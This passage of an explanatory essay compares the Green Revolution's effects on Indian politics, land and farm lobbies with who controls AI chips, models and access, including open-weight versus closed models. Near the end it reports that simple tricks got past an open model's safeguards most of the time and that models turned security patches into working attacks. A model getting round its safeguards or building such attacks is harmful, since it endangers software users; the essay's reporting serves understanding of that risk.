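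The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because Foster and Rosenzweig isolated the effect of yields partly by using which villages had electricity and a bank in 1971, and both could have raised later wages in other ways. The direction of the results is easier to believe, since a factory that sells to the whole country can hire more people without waiting for local farmers to grow richer. Farming still created some work outside agriculture. When yields rose by half, the number of small local service businesses, such as tailors and bakers, rose by about a quarter.

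### What made the gains spread

Pass-through was strongest where the new crop needed more workers, other employers competed for them, and the price of grain could fall. One of these was sometimes enough. Colombian townspeople gained from cheap rice whether or not rice farmers needed more labour, and Punjabi labourers gained from higher wages although the government supported the price of wheat. Pass-through was weak in Bangladesh, where the workforce grew much faster than the work, and in Indian districts with neither rising yields nor factories. (Labourers gained from the seeds partly because somebody had to do the weeding, and AI may create no such need.)

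Powerful people could also change these conditions. Hayami and Ruttan describe estate owners who find hired labour expensive because they have to supervise it, and machines cheap because the government subsidises their loans. If research institutes respond to what these owners want, they will develop labour-saving technology, which makes large estates more efficient and strengthens their owners further. But higher yields also gave other farmers more to gain from fair access to credit, water and land, and so more reason to demand it. Hayami and Ruttan thought this demand for reform had already appeared in many countries, but that institutions that treat the poor fairly were exceedingly hard to design where wealth and political power are extremely unequal.

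## Did the gains turn into lasting political power?

The Indian National Congress, whose leaders came mostly from an urban elite, had led the independence movement and won every national election in India until 1977. It lost power nationally that year and again in 1989, even though its ministers had brought in the new seeds and could take credit for the harvests. If a successful technology simply strengthened whoever is in charge, the Green Revolution should have left the party stronger.

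### Farmers against Congress

The political scientist Aditya Dasgupta argues in *Technological Change and Political Turnover* (2018) that the seeds helped bring Congress down. They gave farmers, who had little say in the party, a stronger reason to seek power and more means of getting it.

ThePrint's *Game-changing Green Revolution may have led to Congress party's decline in India*, an extract from his study, sets out the argument. Farmers who grew HYVs needed fertiliser, pesticide and electricity for their pumps, all of which the government supplied or subsidised. Bigger harvests also pushed down market prices, so the government's purchase price for grain began to matter much more. Local party branches, cooperatives and village councils decided who got the inputs. A farmer growing traditional crops for his own family could ignore most of these bodies, but a farmer growing HYVs wanted his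 own people on them.

The main winners were a "middle peasantry" from the lower and intermediate castes, roughly 30 percent of the population, who owned enough land to profit from the seeds. They now had money for campaigns, and their caste associations gave them a way to organise. Years of good rain also made farmers richer, but without making them more dependent on government policy. Dasgupta found that those years did not produce the same political change, so extra money alone probably wouldn't have been enough.

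Dasgupta's data link the share of each district's farmland under high-yielding varieties (HYVs) to more than 20,000 election races between 1957 and 1987. *Development and Dominant Parties*, an early version of the study, mapped average HYV shares for 1967 to 1987 that ranged from below 12 percent in some districts to above 28 percent in others.

A simple comparison of these districts could mislead, because farmers who were already organising against Congress might also have been quicker to try new seeds. Dasgupta therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect the outcome only by changing adoption. His instrument is zero in every district before the HYVs arrived in the mid-1960s. Afterwards, it is larger in districts where more of the land was already irrigated, which is where the seeds worked best.

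Bhattacharya (2024), in *Technology in Agriculture and Religious Conflict*, used the same kind of instrument, and her figures show how it works. After 1967, each extra percentage point of land under irrigation in 1966 went with about 0.35 points more land under HYVs. Take one district that had irrigated 40 percent of its land and another that had irrigated 10 percent. The first should end up with an HYV share about 10.4 points higher. Now suppose, as an invented figure, that Congress's vote falls by five points more in the first district. The estimate is then

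effect of HYVs = difference in votes ÷ difference in HYV share = −5 ÷ 10.4 ≈ −0.5

or half a point of the Congress vote for each extra point of land under HYVs.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Puzzle of Democratic Monopolies*, Dasgupta (2016) estimated that the seeds accounted for half of Congress's long-run decline. That figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Comparing districts shows where Congress lost more support, but estimating a national total also requires an assumption about how the party would have done if no district had received the seeds.

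### Were irrigated districts changing anyway?

The main threat to this design is that irrigated districts may have been turning against Congress for other reasons. The method compares each district with its own past, so permanent differences between districts do not bias the result. But another change that began around 1966 and mattered more in irrigated districts could. The government began paying more for wheat at about the time the seeds arrived, for example, and farmers with irrigation had the most grain to sell.

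The Emergency could also distort a comparison across the whole country. From 1975 to 1977 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended civil liberties, and officials carried out a forced sterilisation campaign that people in the north especially resented. In the 1977 election Congress lost nearly every seat in the north, including the main wheat states, but did well in the south. Anger about the Emergency could therefore look like an effect of wheat. Comparing districts within the same state would remove much of this problem.

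A standard check is whether irrigated districts were already on a different path before the seeds came. Bhattacharya ran it for religious riots and found no sign of an earlier trend. She also pretended that the seeds had arrived in 1966, a year early in her data, and found no effect. These results are reassuring about riots, but votes could have followed a different path.

The election dates don't show a simple pattern either. Congress lost control of several states in February 1967, when hardly any farmers had grown the new varieties. Four years later Indira Gandhi won a huge victory, which *Economic Policy and Political Gains* attributes partly to the success of the new farm policy. The seeds may therefore have helped the party in power at first. This is compatible with Dasgupta's argument if voters rewarded the government for the first big harvests and farmers organised later, once they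 depended on government prices and fertiliser.

*Social cleavages, party organization, and the end of single-party dominance* offers a different explanation. It compares Indian states and argues that Congress was more likely to lose its dominance where an opposition party already had a strong organisation and where a single social division split the political class into two camps. Both conditions encouraged opposition parties to unite. In India the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, so parties that unite can beat Congress without winning over any of its voters. If Congress has 42 percent of the vote and three opponents have 25, 20 and 13, Congress wins. If the first two opponents merge and keep their voters, they win with 45 percent.

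Both explanations can be right. Richer farmers could fund an opposition party, but they still had to agree on which one to support. The seeds probably contributed to Congress's decline, and there is little sign that they entrenched the party beyond 1971.

One-party dominance later returned to India. Vanaik, in *India's Two Hegemonies*, describes a long period of coalition governments that ended in 2014, when the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, won a majority on its own. In a later study of voting and satellite images, Dasgupta and Amreeta Das link the BJP's rise to the growth of cities. The group that benefited from the seeds had helped remove one dominant party but could not stop the BJP from becoming another.

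### The labourers had no such party

In 1971 many observers expected trouble from people who had gained less. Frankel (1971) warned in *India's Green Revolution* that growing disparities might eventually undermine political stability in the countryside. Landless villagers at Naxalbari in West Bengal had already risen against landlords and the police in 1967 and set off a Maoist insurgency. According to *Asian Drama Revisited*, the unrest of those years was concentrated in the areas that had gained most from the new seeds and fertiliser. The Naxalbari revolt is a poor example of this pattern because it began before the new rice had spread far.

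Dasgupta (2021), in *Weapons of the Weak*, found that the spread of HYVs did not help left-wing parties, though some people had feared it would lead to revolution. It was associated with a rise in dacoity, the Indian legal term for robbery by five or more people. He argues that labourers who lacked the political power to win a share of the gains turned to crime. At the University of Pennsylvania's South Asia Center, he presented household survey evidence that HYVs had also increased inequality within villages.

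In the current version of the study, Dasgupta reports that the link with banditry was concentrated in former zamindari districts, where, he thinks, workers received less of the productivity gain as wages. This fits the idea that the seeds did more social harm where a few families already dominated the land. But a rich harvest is worth stealing even without a grievance, and wealthy landowners may be better at getting the police to record a crime. The result also depends on which districts count as zamindari. Iversen and colleagues showed how much that choice could matter by reclassifying the Central Provinces, and it would be useful to know whether the banditry result holds under the same change.

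The evidence on religious violence is weaker. Bhattacharya studied riots between Hindus and Muslims in about 270 districts from 1957 to 1985, using reports in *The Times of India*. She looked at five outcomes: whether a riot took place, how many there were, whether anyone died, how many people died, and how many days the rioting lasted. Only duration showed a significant effect, which she puts at 1 percent. If the seeds had no effect on anything and the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent level would be

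1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent

She also found more deaths in the northern states, but that result came from one of several further ways she split the data, which again raises the chance that it is a fluke.

Bhattacharya suggests that machines displaced farm workers, leaving more people with little to lose from rioting. She did find fewer men working mainly as cultivators, but her explanation is hard to reconcile with evidence that the seeds themselves usually increased the demand for labour. Most of the riots also took place in towns. Her results are too weak to support the claim that the Green Revolution caused religious conflict.

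### What the farm lobby could keep

The farmers who had helped defeat Congress now had power of their own. They had become entrenched if no later government could take their gains away.

The Indian government introduced guaranteed prices to persuade farmers to grow more, and bought the grain at official market yards. GRAIN, a campaign group that supports small farmers, sees this as part of an effort to win over well-off landowners, and notes that the whole package had become a burden on the budget by the 1980s. The guarantee was worth most to farmers who had a large surplus and lived near a yard where the government was buying. A government committee reported in 2015 that only about 6 percent of Indian farmers sold to official buyers at the guaranteed price.

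The benefits of free electricity are even more uneven. Punjab has supplied it to farm pumps for most of the period since 1997, and several other states have done the same. A farmer who irrigates ten hectares receives about ten times as much of this subsidy as one who irrigates one, and a landless labourer receives none. Because an extra hour of pumping costs the farmer nothing, he has little reason to save water. As the water table falls, everyone has to drill deeper. A small owner who can't afford to must buy water from a neighbour who can, which leaves him dependent, like the villager who relied on the large owner's tube-well.

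Farmers did not always get what they wanted. Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes a wave of protests that achieved little. Some state governments cancelled farm loans, but the amounts were sometimes as small as 10 to 500 rupees, and only a third of small farmers had loans from official lenders. Carnegie Endowment suggests the BJP cared more about urban consumers, who want cheap food.

Three years later the same party tried to change the system itself. In September 2020 Parliament passed three laws that would have let private traders buy crops outside the official yards without paying the yards' fees, set rules for contracts between farmers and companies, and relaxed limits on how much food traders could store. The laws did not abolish guaranteed prices, but farmers feared that if trade moved elsewhere, the yards would decline and the government would stop buying. Starting that November, tens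 of thousands of them, mostly from Punjab, Haryana and western Uttar Pradesh, camped on the roads into Delhi for a year. In November 2021, a few months before elections in Punjab and Uttar Pradesh, the government repealed all three laws.

These were the areas where the Green Revolution had begun, and their farmers had forced a government with a large majority to back down. There is a good case for calling this democratic representation. Dasgupta's thesis describes an old Congress system in which a party with an urban bias kept winning elections in a mostly rural country. In states where Congress lost its dominance, policy shifted in farmers' favour and social spending rose. Congress also began to present itself as a party of the poor to win back votes. On this view, the farmers of 2020 used power they had won fairly to check a ruling party that had pushed the laws through with little consultation.

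The case for capture starts with the burdens that fall on other people. Taxpayers fund the subsidies, future farmers will inherit emptier aquifers, and people in Delhi breathe smoke from the straw that Punjab's farmers burn after the rice harvest. After 2022, officials in Punjab came under pressure to stop the burning, and satellites began to monitor the fires. The number of fires detected fell sharply. Dasgupta measured the scars left on the ground and found that 70 percent of this fall came from farmers burning when no satellite was overhead, plausibly with the help of local officials.

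The farm lobby has been much better at keeping what it has than at getting more. In 2021 protesters forced the BJP to repeal three farm laws, but they did not get the law guaranteeing minimum prices that they also demanded. Their success in defending existing benefits is a form of entrenchment, because voters elsewhere will find it hard to remove benefits that a well-organised minority is ready to defend. It is still much weaker than control of the state, since the lobby had not been able to keep the BJP out of office.

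### Shiva's argument about Punjab

In *The Violence of the Green Revolution* (1991), the environmental activist Vandana Shiva argued that the Green Revolution helped cause the Sikh separatist insurgency that was under way in Punjab by the 1980s and killed many thousands of people. The Green Revolution's promoters had expected abundance to bring peace. She thought economic grievances mattered more than religion in the conflict. In her view, the new farming had tied Punjab's farmers to seeds, fertiliser, credit, river water and prices that the central government controlled, so they blamed Delhi when costs rose and profits shrank. Because most of the farmers were Sikhs and the central government looked Hindu to them, the economic quarrel became a communal one.

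Part of this is convincing, since farmers in Punjab did have serious grievances about water and prices, and Dasgupta also thinks that dependence on government policy drew farmers into politics. But he finds that it led them to vote for opposition parties, so dependence alone can't explain why Punjab turned to violence. Haryana, next door, had much the same seeds, canals and price policy but no comparable insurgency. The army's attack on the Golden Temple in Amritsar in June 1984 and the massacres of Sikhs that November more directly explain how a political dispute became a war.

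The Breakthrough Institute, an American research centre that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, traces the Green Revolution to a class of owners who worked sizable plots of their own, free from feudal landlords and colonial rule. This account describes Punjab's landowners better than Shiva's, which portrays them as victims, but it leaves out the labourers who worked for them.

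### Who owned the land in 2011

Land is an older source of rural power than votes or subsidies. *Land Inequality in India* (Bharti, Blakeslee and Malik, 2026) uses a 2011 census of landholdings that covers 650 million people in 270,000 villages across ten states. The average village had a Gini index of 71, on a scale where zero means every household owns the same amount and 100 means one household owns everything. Among landowners alone the average was 46, so much of the inequality is between people who have land and people who have none. Forty-six percent of all households had no farmland.

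Punjab had the highest share of landless households, at about 73 percent. Along with Bihar, it also had the most villages in which a single owner held more than half the land. Unlike Punjab, Bihar had been zamindari country. The census covers only one year, so without similar figures from 1960, nobody can tell how much of Punjab's inequality is new or whether the Green Revolution created a new class of landlords there. The census also counts a village electrician as landless, just as it does a farm labourer.

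Bharti and colleagues studied the conditions that made HYVs profitable, though they did not test the effect of the seeds themselves. Land inequality was higher where the soil and climate were better for farming, up to about the 60th percentile of predicted productivity, and then levelled off. Where land was better, owners with more than ten hectares held a larger share of it and more households had none. One possible reason, from a theory by the economists Braverman and Stiglitz, is that richer farmers can better afford the complementary inputs, so they gain more and can buy out their neighbours. Early critics of the seeds feared something similar.

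Irrigation allows a sharper comparison. The edge of a canal scheme often depends on the slope of the land, so villages just inside and just outside it should otherwise be similar. The villages inside had a Gini about 0.9 points higher. The zamindari system left a larger difference. Near the border between Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, Bharti and colleagues found that villages on the zamindari side had a Gini 3 to 5 points higher, about sixty years after the states had abolished the system.

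They then estimated statistically how much each possible cause contributed to the differences between villages. History and caste together accounted for 7.8 percent of the variation, farming conditions for 7.0 percent and access to markets for 3.5 percent. More than four-fifths remained unexplained, so no single account of who owns India's land deserves much confidence. The effects of zamindari rule and caste also lasted longer than those of farming conditions. Where many people worked outside farming, the link between good farmland and inequality shrank by half or vanished, while the effects of zamindari rule and caste were as strong as elsewhere.

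Land inequality affected what villages received from the state. Up to a point, more unequal villages had more public facilities, perhaps because wealthy landowners lobbied effectively for them, but villages dominated by one landlord had fewer. But the new seeds seem to have weakened at least one kind of landlord power. In the book project *Agrarian and Political Transformation in the Developing World*, Dasgupta argues that commercial farming broke up the old ties between landlords and peasants through which Congress had gathered votes, so a landlord could keep all his land and still lose control of his village's votes.

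### Marcos, Suharto and Mexico's ruling party

In India, farmers who depended on the state for fertiliser and prices could vote against the people who ran it. Governments elsewhere supplied much the same package to farmers who could not vote against them, or had much less freedom to do so.

Ferdinand Marcos became president of the Philippines at the end of 1965, a year before IRRI released IR8 there. He promoted the new rice and announced in 1968 that the country could feed itself. The rice probably helped him win in 1969, when he became the first president since independence to be re-elected. In 1972 he declared martial law. After a poor harvest he launched Masagana 99, which offered rice farmers loans without collateral to buy seed and fertiliser. Harvests rose, but many borrowers did not repay, and the lending shrank within a few years. The gains in rice did not prevent Marcos's fall in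 1986, which followed an economic crisis, a fraudulent election and mass protests in Manila.

Suharto held power in Indonesia for much longer, from the mid-1960s to 1998. His government distributed seed, fertiliser and credit through the Bimas programme, and a state agency, Bulog, bought and sold rice to keep its price steady. Local officials had planting targets and sometimes forced farmers to grow the new varieties. In 1984 Indonesia, which had been one of the world's largest rice importers, became self-sufficient, and Suharto could then claim he had earned his position. But in 1965 and 1966, before most farmers had seen the new rice, the army and its allies had killed hundreds of thousands of suspected communists and destroyed the main organisations of poor peasants. His government later barred political parties from organising in the villages, so farmers there, who depended on the state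 as much as Punjab's did, had no opposition party to turn to.

In Mexico, the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its forerunners governed from 1929 to 2000. The wheat programme mainly helped owners of large irrigated farms in the north-west. Most peasants farmed state-granted land that they could not legally sell, and they often had to go through the party's peasant confederation to get land or credit. This system predated semi-dwarf wheat, so the seeds did not create the PRI's power. They also did not protect the big growers from it. In 1976 President Luis Echeverría expropriated irrigated land from some of the richest wheat farmers in Sonora and gave it to peasants.

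Three cases can't show how long these governments would have lasted with poorer harvests. Suharto and the PRI had taken control of the countryside before the new seeds arrived, and good harvests made that control easier to maintain. The Indian government had just as much influence over the supply of fertiliser, credit and water, but farmers could vote against it at the next election.

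## Who controlled the seeds, and who controls AI?

Governments could ration fertiliser, credit and canal water, but nobody could ration the new wheat and rice seed for long. Wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves, so the harvested grain grows into plants almost identical to the ones it came from. A farmer who sows 100 kilos of high-yielding wheat on one hectare might harvest three tons. If he and his neighbours sowed all the grain from each harvest, the wheat would cover 30 hectares the next winter and 900 the winter after.

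The public institutes that bred these varieties did not try to prevent this. They released the varieties into the public domain, and Gollin and colleagues argue that neither ownership rights nor weak governments did much to slow their spread. A handful of institutes supplied most of the early varieties. Around 1960 India's entire national rice programme made a few dozen crosses a year, while IRRI's breeders averaged more than 2,500 a year in the institute's early period. But these institutes had no further control over a farmer once he had the seed.

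India relied heavily on American wheat in the mid-1960s, and President Lyndon Johnson began approving shipments only a month or two at a time. He wanted India to reform its farm policy, and he resented its criticism of the war in Vietnam. India needed more grain as people ate each shipment, so Johnson could threaten to withhold the next one. The seed India bought from Mexico in 1966 gave nobody this kind of leverage, because each harvest supplied the next year's seed.

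### What the donors could still decide

The people who paid for the breeding decided which crops came first. Colonial research concentrated on crops such as sugar, which supplied industry or consumers in the colonising country. After the Second World War, American foundations and Western aid agencies began funding research on food. They started with rice, wheat and maize, and in 1967 added centres in Nigeria and Colombia to work on other crops and climates.

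Their motives were partly humanitarian and partly strategic. Western governments feared that poor peasants in Asia and Latin America would support communist revolutions. Gollin and colleagues doubt it was a coincidence that the United States backed a wheat programme in Mexico, and backed rice research while being drawn into a war in Indochina.

This considerable power helps explain why cassava growers waited much longer than wheat growers for their first high-yielding varieties. Public money also let breeders work on problems that many countries shared, instead of on whatever the richest farmers would pay for. But the donors could not decide who would plant the seed or how those farmers would vote.

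### Seed that farmers must buy again

Hybrid crops give the breeder more control. To make hybrid maize, a breeder crosses two inbred lines, and the offspring yield much more than either parent. Where the parents carry different versions of a gene, A and a, every hybrid plant has one of each. When these plants pollinate one another, only half of their offspring have the mixed pair Aa, while a quarter have AA and a quarter have aa. On average, about half of the hybrid's advantage disappears:

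yield from saved seed ≈ hybrid yield − ½ × (hybrid yield − average yield of the parent lines)

If the parent lines yield two tons per hectare and the hybrid yields six, seed saved from the hybrid crop yields about four. Most commercial farmers would rather buy fresh seed, so whoever owns the parent lines can sell to them every year. India's early high-yielding varieties of maize, sorghum and pearl millet were largely hybrids, so the freedom to save seed applied mainly to wheat and rice.

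A patent can have the same effect on a crop that breeds true. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them, and kept seed from the plants that survived a weedkiller. Those plants carried a trait that the seed company Monsanto had patented. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Bowman had infringed the patent by growing new copies of the seed without permission.

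The companies that own such seed have also merged. Dow merged with DuPont and ChemChina bought Syngenta in 2017, and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. These firms sell much of the world's commercial seed, along with many of the pesticides farmers use on it. Still, farmers can change suppliers between seasons, and in many places they can go back to public varieties. A seed company's control over them depends on how good those alternatives are.

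### Control of AI, layer by layer

AI applications run on models, which run on specialised chips in data centres. The table uses figures from the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | NVIDIA and AMD design most of the chips for training models. TSMC, in Taiwan, leads in making them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. | At least $220 million for one of these ASML machines |
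| Data centres | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle dominate construction in the United States. | More than $750 billion of projected investment in 2026, which exceeds Argentina's GDP |
| Models | The leading developers are mostly American or Chinese. | At least 94 companies built more than 250 general-purpose models between 2018 and 2024 |
| Applications | Developers work in most countries. | More than 206,000 AI projects in 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code |

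Chips are the most tightly controlled part of AI. India has more AI activity on GitHub than any rich country except the United States, but Indian developers still need somebody else's chips, and often somebody else's models and servers.

Owning raw materials does not by itself give a country much control. Gallium, a metal used in high-performance chips, is a by-product of processing bauxite. Guinea has the world's largest bauxite reserves but lacks the plants to process the ore, and in 2022 it sent 81.5 percent of its bauxite exports to China. China now produces 99 percent of the world's gallium.

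The largest companies increasingly work in several layers. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft rent out computing power, train models and design their own chips. This can make AI cheaper, because separate companies no longer each add a profit margin. But a company that owns several layers can refuse to supply a rival, or charge it more, so a newcomer may have to enter all of those layers to compete.

Models are less concentrated than chips, and the lead has changed hands several times since early 2025. The World Bank is more worried about openness. Among newly released models that researchers consider notable, the share that were open fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025. Meta, which had released several strong open models, paused work on its most powerful one and launched a closed model, Muse Spark. The World Bank calls this "a closing window", but that may be too gloomy,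 because the 2020 figure was a peak, the share was still 50 percent in 2023, and it hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

### Access that a supplier can withdraw

Access means being able to afford a technology and use it without needing the supplier's continued permission. AI has become much more affordable. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The price of a million tokens from a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from around $20 in late 2022 to seven cents two years later.

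People who use a closed model need the developer's continuing permission, because they never receive a copy of it. They send a request to the developer's computers and get back an answer, much as India received its wheat one shipment at a time. The developer can raise the price, change the rules, replace the model or stop serving a customer. It can also run out of capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing power.

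A developer can also limit a model to users it chooses. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. According to the company's account in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it offered the model only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

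There was a good reason for this decision, but it still meant that a private company chose who got a powerful tool first. A plant breeder could keep a new variety in the greenhouse, but once he let a few chosen farmers grow it, they had seed they could pass on.

Anthropic's control over this ability lasted only a few months. In August the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued that open models were improving too fast for anyone to keep such abilities from bad actors. Uren was right about the trend, but even a few months' delay gives defenders time to repair a lot of software.

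States can cut off the chips and materials that AI depends on. Since 2018 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips, which forced NVIDIA and AMD to halt or modify sales to major Chinese customers. China has restricted exports of rare earths and the technology for processing them, although it suspended several of its latest measures until November 2026.

This kind of dependence can matter even if nobody makes a threat. In the village with the tube-well, a small owner might decide, without being asked, not to campaign against the large owner's brother. The World Bank sees something similar in the history of genetically modified crops. Countries with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on trade in modified organisms, early, while countries closer to the United States ratified it later or not at all. The Bank thinks the same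 forces are at work in Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, whose members tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade. This is only a correlation. Allies often agree with each other, and a country that sells food to Europe has its own reasons to follow European rules.

### Governments and the companies

Companies also have considerable influence over governments. The number of firms lobbying the US government on AI issues nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025. Officials often depend on the companies they regulate to explain what the technology can do. A company can also threaten to stop supplying a government, and the threat is credible because changing suppliers is expensive.

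A government gains bargaining power once a company has built something it cannot move. Before construction, governments compete to attract a data centre, and India has offered foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047. Afterwards, the host government can raise taxes or renegotiate the price of electricity. Economists call this the "obsolescing bargain". Companies that expect this may invest less.

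Officials and contractors can also collude. In Indonesia, investigators found that officials had rigged the contract for a temporary national data centre in return for kickbacks. Checks on the officials worked in that case. Where such checks fail, officials could use AI contracts to reward political allies, as fertiliser and credit were used in some villages.

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far a supplier can limit a powerful state. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The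 Next Web, October 2026).

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

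A seed breeder could hardly have got into such a dispute, because IRRI had no way to stop Marcos or Suharto from using its rice to win support. People who fear state surveillance may be glad that an AI supplier can refuse, while others will ask why a company that nobody elected should limit what an elected government does. The American government could retaliate because it was a large customer with legal power over the company, but a small country in a similar dispute with a foreign supplier would have neither advantage.

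### How far behind are the open models?

Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of an open-weight model without permission. How useful this is depends on how good the models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a combined index of tests and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it.

On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows between releases, and Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real gap could be longer.

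Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

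These delays are tiny by the standards of farming. Hybrid maize took more than a decade to get from Iowa to Alabama. But a few months could matter more if AI speeds up its own development.

Most of the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key releases for 2026, all by Moonshot or Zhipu. It also distinguishes open weights from open source, which means publishing the training data and code along with the weights. Research groups such as Ai2 and EleutherAI publish all three, but the big companies rarely do. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with a full account of its training data. People who download such a model can run and alter it but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

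### Are open weights the free seed of AI?

Justin Yifu Lin, an economist at Peking University and a former chief economist of the World Bank, thinks open models could help poorer countries catch up. In an interview reported in *Open-weight AI could give the Global South a second chance* (Zhao, 2026), he argues that the earlier industrial revolutions left these countries behind, but this time the most advanced technology is within their reach. A programmer in Lagos or Jakarta can download an open model and adapt it without negotiating with its owner.

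Lin also sees an advantage in entering an industry late, because a country with no old equipment or methods to replace can use AI from the start. He advises countries to begin with industries that suit the labour, skills and resources they already have.

Early signs suggest that people do adapt these models. Developers have made more than 151,000 variants of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of them runs Sunflower, a Ugandan chatbot that gives farming advice in dozens of local languages. National plant breeders did something similar when they crossed IRRI's rice with local varieties.

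The interview appeared in a Chinese state-run outlet, and Lin presents open release as a Chinese contribution to the world. Both are reasons for caution about his account of China's motives, but a downloaded model works the same whatever those motives were. Lin himself says that a model is not enough and that each country needs local talent to use it.

Running costs are a more serious problem for the comparison with seed. Farmers already had fields to plant, but few people have a rack of AI chips. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes up one byte. Just loading it would then take at least ten chips with 100 gigabytes each.

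Most users would therefore rent computing power from a cloud company, and the same few firms make the chips in either case. Renting an open model still gives them more freedom than renting a closed one, because several companies can offer the same model and compete on price. Smaller models also improve quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance that the best models had reached a year or less earlier. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. The cost objection, though strong for the largest models, is weak for jobs like this one.

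Users also depend on somebody releasing the next model. An old model keeps working, but it may soon be useless for fraud detection or cyberdefence, because attackers will have something newer. Farmers faced a similar problem when pests adapted to the early HYVs, but publicly funded centres kept breeding replacements. No comparable institution supplies frontier AI models.

Most companies that release open models do so for commercial reasons that could change. A company tends to open its technology when it expects to earn more in related markets than it loses in the market it opens. Moonshot, for example, can let other firms host Kimi and so spread it well beyond what its own limited computers could serve. If its situation changes, it can keep the next version closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Governments could also restrict releases. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026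 and decided against it.

Misuse is the hardest objection to answer. Wheat seed is not much use for attacking people, but Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this conclusion, but Epoch AI also found the model dangerous. Programmers sometimes publish the code that repairs a security flaw before users receive the update. For six releases of Firefox, GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

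Defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, so the overall effect is uncertain. But once people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model or ban a criminal from using it. A developer that kept that control could also cut off a hospital or a government. By contrast, releasing wheat seed freely removed the supplier's power at almost no risk to anyone else.

Open weights are therefore a partial equivalent of free seed. Users can keep the model they have permanently, which matters a great deal to anyone who fears losing access, but they do not get the chips to run it or any right to the next model.

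### Who chooses what researchers work on?

Even if every model were open, a few companies would still decide what to build. The economist Daron Acemoglu made this argument in a 2020 essay for Project Syndicate. He thought American and Chinese technology companies were putting too much effort into replacing workers, which would poorly suit countries like India, where labour is plentiful and capital is scarce. He wanted more AI that helps teachers, health workers and small farmers do their jobs better.

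Acemoglu called for "a Green Revolution for AI". He said that Western foundations paid for the original, but that developing countries provided most of the intellectual leadership and set out to create technology that suited their own needs. He hoped those countries would do the same with AI, with help from organisations such as the United Nations.

Acemoglu's history is too generous to the Green Revolution. He credits IR8 partly to Gurdev Singh Khush, who joined IRRI in 1967, after IR8's release. Gollin and colleagues say that international institutes, with foreign donors, developed almost all of the early technology. Indian and other national scientists did essential work testing the varieties and adapting them to local conditions, but they did not set the original agenda. If they had, dryland crops might have received attention sooner.

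AI has also changed since 2020. Companies used to build a separate system for each task, but the same general-purpose model can now replace a call-centre worker in Manila or help a nurse in Kampala. So the developer's intentions now matter less, though they still affect which languages and skills a model handles well.

Acemoglu's main point holds despite these objections, because the Green Revolution showed that public and charitable money can direct a major technology towards needs that companies neglect. It also showed that the funders bring their own priorities. Countries that want AI research to serve their needs would have to help choose the projects, and probably pay for some of them.

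## Who can put AI to good use today?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). ChatGPT reached poorer countries sooner than earlier technologies did. According to the World Bank, these countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich countries, electricity about 40 years after, and computers and the internet about 20 years after. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic.

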